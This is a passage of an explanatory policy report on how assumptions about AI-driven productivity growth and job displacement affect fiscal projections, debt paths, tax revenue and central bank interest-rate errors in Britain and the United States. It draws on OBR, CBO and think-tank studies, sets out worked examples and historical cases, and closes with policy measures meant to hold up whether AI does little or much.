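| Wynne and Derr (Dallas Fed) | End of scarcity, or extinction | None given | None given | The authors' |
| Korinek (IMF magazine) | AGI within five years | Over 10% | Much faster than in recent decades | The author's |
| Barhoumi and colleagues (IMF) | AI can do most tasks by the early 2030s and spreads rapidly | None given | None given | The authors', from a workshop |
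| Karger and colleagues (Chicago Fed) | AI surpasses people at most tasks by the end of 2030 | 14% | 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 | Economists in a survey |
| OBR, long-run scenarios | Faster productivity growth | None given | Productivity grows by close to 2% a year | The OBR's |

Only the last row shows an institution's own projection, and the projected outcome is well within historical experience. A Federal Reserve bank or the IMF may publish a paper on AGI without changing its forecasts.

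### Why institutions leave extreme outcomes out

One reason to leave out an extreme scenario is to protect credibility. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that the Dallas Fed's two extreme lines came from no model, regression or spreadsheet. The criticism is fair, even though the lines' authors called them hypothetical, and it could make readers trust the bank's other work less. But economists now have models and surveys from which to build a better scenario, and leaving out a possibility can also damage credibility. Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that the Bank of England commissioned Bernanke's review after it, like many central banks, had failed to foresee a lasting rise in inflation.

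Legal remits are another obstacle. CBO must assume current law, and the OBR assumes broadly unchanged policy and cannot model alternative policies. If AI did most of the work, parliaments would almost certainly rewrite the tax and benefit systems, so a projection that held them fixed would describe a situation that could not last. Yet the OBR already publishes such projections, including a long-run baseline in which debt reaches about 300% of GDP by the 2070s, a path it calls unsustainable. The remit restricts what the OBR can assume about policy but leaves it free to vary its assumptions about technology.

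The OBR has already left a plausible outcome out of its long-run baseline, which assumes fifty years of smooth growth, although major shocks have hit Britain roughly once a decade. Tom Josephs, another member of the OBR's committee, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that a scenario with regular shocks was more plausible than the baseline.

Governments might also spend gains that never arrive. Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, pointed out that British public spending mostly rose in line with GDP in the second half of the twentieth century. Miles asked whether today's voters should "roll the dice" for a future generation by putting off tax rises or spending cuts in the hope that AI will make them unnecessary. This risk is a strong argument against a higher baseline, but a weaker one against a separate scenario. The argument also depends on a large change helping the budget.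 If AI mainly replaced workers, tax revenue could fall, so it would not be cautious to leave that outcome out.

Forecasters have no historical data on a change this large. As Wynne and Derr show, US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and computers. This record justifies giving a break in growth a low probability, but not a probability of zero. If the chance of a break were 5% in every decade, there would still be a 46% chance of fifteen decades without one. This calculation treats a break as a random event, which the arrival of AI is not, so the record is even weaker evidence about AI than these odds suggest.

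Barhoumi and colleagues find little evidence in current real interest rates that investors expect very fast growth soon. But if investors gave such growth a small probability, the effect on rates would be hard to detect. Under the simple formula that links the neutral rate to expected growth, with σ at 1, a 5% chance of an extra 10 percentage points of growth would raise interest rates by only about half a point, and government borrowing could equally explain a rise of that size.

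### Acting without a precise probability

A finance ministry can reasonably object that it can't act on a scenario without a probability. Suppose it could spend £1 billion now on a system for paying people quickly after mass job losses, and the system would save £50 billion if AI caused such losses. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of those losses is above 2%, so the ministry can't decide from a description of the losses alone, however detailed.

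Barhoumi and colleagues reply that governments should look for policies that work across many scenarios. For example, better data on how firms use AI would be useful whether growth reached 2% or 10%. Korinek suggests programmes that start small, such as a modest basic income that a government could expand if wages collapsed. He also wants expert teams to update the probabilities regularly. These proposals work for cheap or reversible measures, but not for a decision such as whether to delay a large tax rise because AI might make it unnecessary.

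For many decisions, a rough range of probabilities would be enough. If forecasters could say only that the chance of mass job losses was between 3% and 10%, the ministry would know that the £1 billion was worth spending. But if the 10 pp growth outcome had the same range, the average boost from AI could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.2 pp a year, which is far too imprecise for a baseline.

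## What a wrong AI assumption costs budgets and monetary policy

A finance ministry that expects too much from AI borrows more than it planned, while one that expects too little raises taxes or cuts spending unnecessarily. A central bank that makes the same mistakes risks inflation or unemployment. The AI effects in official baselines are so small that an error in them does less harm than many ordinary forecast errors. The harm becomes much greater if politicians budget for a boom, or if AI displaces many workers before anyone has prepared to support them.

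### How productivity reaches the deficit

Higher productivity raises wages, profits and consumer spending, and therefore tax revenue. It also raises some public spending, because the government must raise pay to keep nurses and teachers, and because certain benefits are linked to wages. Other spending follows prices or fixed budgets, so it shrinks relative to a faster-growing economy. Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, so the government pays more interest on new debt and on old debt when it refinances.

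Economists summarise the effect on debt in a formula:

yearly change in debt ratio ≈ primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

If debt equals 100% of GDP, an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth lowers the debt-to-GDP ratio by about 0.5 points a year. If interest rates on the whole debt also rise by 0.5 points, that gain disappears, and the only remaining effect on the ratio comes from the change in the primary deficit (borrowing excluding interest payments). The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, points out that the gap between growth and interest rates matters more the larger the debt is.

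*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI could affect US output and federal debt. In its simplest scenario, AI raises annual TFP growth in the business sector by 0.5 percentage points for thirty years, on top of what CBO already assumes. GDP ends up 16% higher, and federal debt reaches 136% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%.

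| Source of the change | Effect on debt after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Lower spending relative to GDP | −30 points |
| Higher revenue relative to GDP | −2 points |
| Larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt | −7 points |
| Total | −39 points |

More than three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Benefits from Social Security, the US state pension, rise with wages until people retire and with prices afterwards, so pensioners' incomes would fall behind workers' incomes. Defence, transport and education budgets would also shrink relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would see this as a continuation of current policy. Over the past six decades, neither federal revenue nor spending on most smaller programmes has shown a trend relative to GDP.

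The estimate also depends on interest rates, which CBO expects to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth. If rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that faster productivity growth would raise health prices and real interest rates, making the US deficit 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%. The point about health is reasonable, because if AI makes lawyers more productive but not nurses, hospitals still have to raise nurses' pay to keep them. CBO's analysis leaves this effect on Medicare, the health programme for older people, out of the first ten years, so it may be somewhat too favourable over that period. But Dynan and colleagues include higher interest rates throughout and higher Medicare costs in later decades, and they still find a large fall in debt.

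### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

CBO publishes rules of thumb for how small errors in its economic forecast would affect the budget. In the 2024 edition, CBO tested productivity or labour force growth that was 0.1 percentage points slower than projected, and interest rates or inflation that were 0.1 percentage points higher. In the latest edition, *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), each of the four scenarios would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027–2036, or 0.7% to 1.6% of the $24.4 trillion CBO projects.

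Since CBO expects AI to add 0.1 pp a year, this range is roughly what it would cost if AI added nothing. The rules of thumb are about symmetric, so if AI added 0.6 pp a year instead of 0.1, deficits would shrink by about five times as much, or $0.8 trillion to $1.9 trillion. At least nine tenths of the projected borrowing would remain.

The White House's growth forecast could be wrong by much more. *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*, from the think tank American Action Forum, compares the same budget under CBO's assumptions and the administration's. Debt reaches 121% of GDP in 2036 on CBO's assumptions but only 94% on the administration's. The administration projects an economy about 12% larger than CBO does by then, which alone would lower the debt ratio from 121% to 108%. The other 14 points must come from lower borrowing, partly because faster growth would bring in more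 revenue.

Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated in October 2025 that cutting forecast productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year would add about £7 billion to borrowing in 2029-30. Thwaites and Christensen found an effect of the same size, estimating that a cut of 0.2 percentage points would cost £14 billion, equivalent to about 2p on the basic rate of income tax. They calculated that this cost would grow by roughly another £4 billion in each later year of slow growth.

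This rule gives a rough estimate of AI's effect on the British budget. If AI's contribution to growth rises evenly from 0.04 pp in 2026 to 0.2 pp in 2030, output is about 0.4% higher by the end of 2029. An extra 0.1 pp of growth a year for four years would raise output by the same amount, so AI reduces borrowing by about £7 billion in 2029-30. If the rise in AI's contribution starts a year later, the reduction is about £4 billion. In its October 2026 forecast, the OBR expected the government to meet its main fiscal target for 2029-30 with £15 billion to spare, so between a quarter and a half of that margin depends on AI.

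Other forecast changes can easily outweigh an effect of this size. When the OBR cut its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 pp in November 2025, the rule implied about £21 billion of extra borrowing. Yet Ridpath (2025) shows in *The public finances* that the OBR raised its forecast of underlying revenue by £16 billion, because other changes more than made up for weaker productivity. The Institute for Fiscal Studies also notes that the cost depends on whose wages are affected, since high earners pay more tax. The Treasury would gain more than the rule implies if AI mainly raised the pay of well-paid professionals, and lose more if AI replaced them.

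### The OBR's fifty-year scenarios

Small differences in growth matter far more over fifty years. In its July 2026 report, the OBR projects that British debt will rise from 95% of GDP in 2030-31 to about 300% in 2075-76 if policy does not change. This baseline already assumes that TFP growth rises from 0.8% to 1.0% a year, which the OBR attributes to AI and the fading effects of Brexit.

| Scenario | TFP growth | GDP in 2075-76, compared with baseline | Primary deficit in 2075-76 | Debt in 2075-76 |
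|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0% | | 7.3% of GDP | About 300% of GDP |
| Higher productivity, restrained spending | 1.3% | +17% | 2.3% of GDP | About 180% of GDP |
| Higher productivity, spending keeps pace with GDP | 1.3% | +17% | About the same as in the baseline | Slightly below the baseline |
| Lower productivity | 0.2% | −35% | 23% of GDP | Rises almost 2½ times as fast as in the baseline |

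The OBR names a larger effect from AI as one reason TFP might grow by 1.3% a year, its average rate in the three decades before the 2008 financial crisis. Growth at that rate would leave debt lower than in the baseline by about 120% of GDP, though still almost twice as high as in 2030-31.

Nearly all of this gain depends on how governments spend the proceeds. In the restrained version, public-sector pay, pensions, welfare payments and public investment rise with earnings or GDP, while other spending stays at its baseline level in real terms. By 2075-76 that lowers spending by about 5% of GDP. If spending instead keeps pace with GDP, as it broadly has for the past fifty years, most of the improvement in debt disappears. The OBR therefore regards the gain in the restrained version as probably the largest that higher productivity could bring to the public finances.

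Even the small gain that remains depends on interest rates. The OBR assumes that rates do not change when productivity grows faster, which makes it slightly easier for GDP to grow faster than debt. If rates rose as much as TFP growth, as CBO expects in the United States, little of that gain would be left.

The effect on budgets also depends on which industries AI improves. In the baseline, health spending rises from 8% of GDP to 13%, partly because productivity grows more slowly in hospitals than in the rest of the economy. Without such extra cost pressures, it would reach only about 9%. AI that helped hospitals match productivity growth elsewhere could therefore save about 4% of GDP a year, almost as much as the restrained scenario saves through faster growth in the whole economy. The government would save this much only if it didn't spend the money on more treatment, and patients who lived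 longer would also draw pensions for longer.

### When income moves from wages to profits

The scenarios above assume that workers keep their share of national income. If AI replaces workers, more income will go to the owners of capital, and most governments tax income from capital less than wages. The OBR puts the effective tax rate, the share of income that the government collects, at 46% for wages and 27% for profits.

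The table applies these rates to an invented economy that starts with £60 of wages and £40 of profits. AI then raises total income by 10%.

| | Wages | Profits | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £60 | £40 | £38.40 | 38.4% |
| Workers and owners gain in proportion | £66 | £44 | £42.24 | 38.4% |
| Owners receive the whole gain | £60 | £50 | £41.10 | 37.4% |
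| Owners gain and wages fall | £50 | £60 | £39.20 | 35.6% |

In the last row, the economy is 10% larger, but revenue is only 2% higher. If public spending had risen with the economy, the deficit would have grown even though the technology succeeded.

In the OBR's own, more extreme illustration, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075-76, while GDP stays at its baseline level. Each pound that moves from wages to profits costs the government 19p, so tax revenue falls by nearly 4% of GDP. That loss would cancel most of the saving from restrained spending in the higher productivity scenario.

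A fall this large is at the upper end of the estimates in the studies the OBR reviewed. Labour's share of British income has been roughly stable since the mid-1980s, even though almost every office acquired computers in that time. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10% of the labour force and assist another 30%. On the other hand, the illustration assumes that existing taxes would apply to all the new profits. If the profits went to AI companies abroad, the British government might collect much less than 27%.

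American studies also find that AI would help the budget less than its effect on GDP suggests. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026), from the Budget Lab at Yale, estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, or about 9% of the average annual deficit CBO projects for 2027–2036. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the gain is limited because income would shift away from workers, whom the United States taxes at relatively high rates.

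Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, simulate a once-in-a-generation productivity boom. An ordinary boom of that size would cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% within ten years. But an AI boom might lengthen lives, push people out of work, shift income to capital, raise interest rates and start a military AI race. Together these effects could reverse more than half of the improvement and leave the deficit above 4%. The military effect is the most speculative, since no economic model can predict an arms race.

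A shift in income towards high earners can have the opposite effect. In a second scenario, Dynan and colleagues give all the extra income to the richest fifth of households, who pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. Debt falls below the baseline by 49% of GDP instead of 39%, because the government collects more tax from the same growth.

The Budget Lab's harshest scenario doubles the boost to TFP growth to 1 percentage point a year, but 6% of workers lose their jobs and owners of capital receive all the gains. Debt ends up 49 points below the baseline, the same as with the half-point boost, according to Columbia Gorge News. The job losses and the shift of income to capital therefore cancel the fiscal benefit of the extra growth. The estimate excludes any new aid for people who lose work. In another Budget Lab study, reported in Axios' *What an AI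 productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), US debt stops rising relative to GDP only when productivity grows strongly without mass unemployment.

### What the same error does to interest rates

Central banks set interest rates partly by judging how much spare capacity the economy has, so if they misjudge AI's effect, they also misjudge the output gap. Under the Taylor rule from the section on central banks, the interest rate rises by half a point for each point of output gap, one point for each point of r* and 1.5 points for each point of inflation.

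If AI raises potential output by 0.3% a year and the central bank doesn't notice, then after three years potential output is about 0.9% higher than the bank thinks. The bank therefore overestimates the output gap by 0.9 points and sees overheating where there is none. A policy rule that raises the interest rate by 0.5 points for each point of output gap would then set the rate 0.45 points too high.

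But faster growth probably also raises the neutral rate, r*. If r* has risen by 0.3 points and the bank has missed that too, this second error makes its interest rate 0.3 points too low. The table combines the two errors.

| Years since AI raised growth | Effect of the wrong output gap | Effect of the wrong r* | Total error in the interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.15 points | −0.3 points | 0.15 points too low |
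| 2 | +0.30 | −0.3 | None |
| 3 | +0.45 | −0.3 | 0.15 points too high |
| 5 | +0.75 | −0.3 | 0.45 points too high |

A central bank that misses AI's boost to growth will at first set interest rates slightly too low, because it underestimates the neutral rate (r*). It will later set them too high, because it also underestimates potential output, and that error grows every year while the error in r* stays the same size. If r* rises by twice as much as growth, which some economists think possible, rates stay too low until the fourth year.

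The errors reverse sign if a central bank counts on a productivity gain that does not arrive. Suppose it expects AI to add 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, and AI adds nothing. After three years, the bank overestimates potential output by about 3% and sets its interest rate 1.5 points too low as a result. If it has also raised its estimate of r* by 1 point, the rate is only 0.5 points too low. Citing AI's effect on capacity as a reason to cut rates while ignoring its effect on r* would therefore make the error three times as large.

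Inflation eventually reveals these mistakes. When potential output is higher than a bank believes, prices rise more slowly than it forecasts. Each 0.1-point shortfall in inflation lowers the rule's interest rate by 0.15 points, enough to cancel the table's third-year error. But a bank could easily blame such a small shortfall on energy prices or a stronger currency.

### The 1970s and the late 1990s

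US productivity growth slowed from nearly 3% a year before 1973 to little more than 1% for the rest of the decade. Federal Reserve officials were slow to recognise the change. They thought the economy had a lot of spare capacity, so they kept interest rates too low. They tended to blame rising prices on oil, which did contribute, and on other special causes. Inflation averaged 13.5% in 1980. To bring it down, the Fed raised its interest rate to almost 20%, and unemployment reached 10.8% in the recession that followed.

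If productivity growth falls by 1.5 percentage points and a central bank doesn't notice for four years, it will overestimate potential output by about 6%. Under the Taylor rule, it would then set its interest rate 3 points too low, or 1.5 points too low if it also overestimates r* by 1.5 points.

In the late 1990s, productivity grew faster than forecasters expected, and there was a risk that the Fed would raise interest rates to stop overheating that was not happening. Unemployment fell from 5.4% in 1996 to 4.0% in 2000, below the level many economists then considered safe. If the Fed had kept unemployment at 5.4%, about 2 million fewer people would have had jobs in 2000.

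The Fed avoided most of that harm because it paid attention to inflation, which stayed moderate, and gave less weight to estimates of spare capacity. In the 1970s it had trusted such estimates even as inflation rose. Both decades show why a central bank that is unsure about AI should rely less on its estimate of the output gap and take repeated inflation surprises seriously.

The 1970s error did more damage, but partly because it lasted so long. Once people expected high inflation, workers asked for larger pay rises and firms raised prices in advance, so the Fed needed a deep recession to restore confidence. A central bank that has kept rates too high can cut them within weeks, although some people who lost their jobs may never fully recover. Overestimating AI is therefore somewhat riskier for a central bank than underestimating it by the same amount, especially when inflation is already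 above target.

### Which mistakes governments can undo

Suppose the British government counts on AI to add an extra 0.5 pp a year to growth for four years. By the Institute for Fiscal Studies' rule, that would be worth about £35 billion in 2029-30, which the government promises to voters in tax cuts and higher spending. If the growth does not come, it has to take back £35 billion a year, equivalent to about 5p on the basic rate of income tax. A more cautious government that promised nothing would have £35 billion a year to give away if the growth came, which is much easier than taking the same amount back.

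Delay makes the first mistake worse. The OBR calculates that Britain could keep debt at 95% of GDP in 2075-76 by permanently improving the primary balance by 3.8% of GDP from 2031-32. If governments waited until the early 2050s, perhaps hoping that AI would solve the problem, they would need to improve it by 8% of GDP. Rising debt could also push up interest rates. In the OBR's model, letting debt reach 300% of GDP adds 2.2 percentage points to real interest rates, an effect the baseline does not include.

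The United States made promises of this kind after the last technology boom. In January 2001, CBO projected budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over ten years. Congress cut taxes that summer, and by 2002 the budget was in deficit again. Productivity kept growing quickly until 2004, but much of the deterioration was caused by a recession, wars and a collapse in share prices, which reduced the tax investors paid on their gains. The same could happen with an AI boom, and a government that forecast productivity correctly could still collect less revenue than it expected.

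Underestimating AI also does harm, because it may lead a government to close services, postpone a railway or raise taxes unnecessarily. The government can restore most budgets later, but it cannot make up for the five years a child spent in an overcrowded school. Small errors do limited harm. If AI added 0.1 pp a year more than the OBR expects, the unnecessary savings would amount to about £7 billion in 2029-30, less than half a per cent of public spending.

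The hardest mistake to undo is failing to prepare for rapid job losses. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that workers who lose their jobs often earn less for many years. A decade after US telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Areas that lost factories to Chinese competition in the 2000s generally recovered their employment, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs. Men who lost long-held jobs had much higher death rates in the following year, and a difference was still detectable two decades later.

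A government can use different AI assumptions for different purposes. It can use a low estimate of AI's effect on growth when deciding how much to promise, and a high estimate of job displacement when checking whether its benefit offices could cope. Each estimate guards against the mistake that is harder to reverse, so using both is a sensible precaution even though they look inconsistent as forecasts.

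### Measures that help in either case

The best measures cost little if AI disappoints and help a lot if it arrives quickly. The table applies that test to several proposals.

| Measure | If AI does little | If AI grows fast and displaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modernise unemployment benefits | Helps in any recession, at a modest cost | The government can pay many more people quickly |
| Narrow the gap between taxes on wages and profits | Some loss of investment if profit taxes rise | Revenue depends less on who receives the gains |
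| Cut taxes only after revenue has risen | No unfunded promises | People wait a few years for their share |
| Borrow to buy shares in AI companies | Share prices may fall, leaving debt behind | The public receives part of the profits |
| Start a universal basic income now | A very large permanent cost | Everyone has some income without a job |

The case for modernising unemployment benefits is the strongest. Dynan and colleagues point out that the US system already exists and does not require officials to decide whether AI caused a job loss. It usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation. Longer benefits would give people more time, but recipients tend to look for work less urgently, so the government could make the extra weeks conditional on training. It could also prepare the extension now and start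 it only if unemployment rose.

Changing taxes involves a more difficult trade-off. In the £100 economy, a single rate of 38.4% on wages and profits would raise £42.24 after AI, however the gain was split between them. But it would increase the tax rate on profits from 27%, which could discourage investment or send it abroad. A smaller increase would protect revenue only partly, but with less risk to investment. The government could also tax consumption. It would then collect revenue when owners of capital spend their gains, but less from those who save most of their income.

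Public ownership of AI companies protects the budget if AI moves income from wages to profits, because the government gains as a shareholder while it loses tax revenue. But if investors lose confidence in AI, the government's shares lose value at the same time as tax revenue falls. Dynan and colleagues describe buying shares with borrowed money as a leveraged bet, and they warn that a budget office could make the finances look too healthy by counting the expected returns without allowing for risk.

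A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, fails the test at present. Paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Funding this before AI has increased output would require enormous tax rises or cuts to existing benefits, and withdrawing the payments later would be very hard. A government could still build the bank-account and identity records needed to pay everyone. Those would be useful in the next recession or pandemic even if AI never caused mass unemployment.
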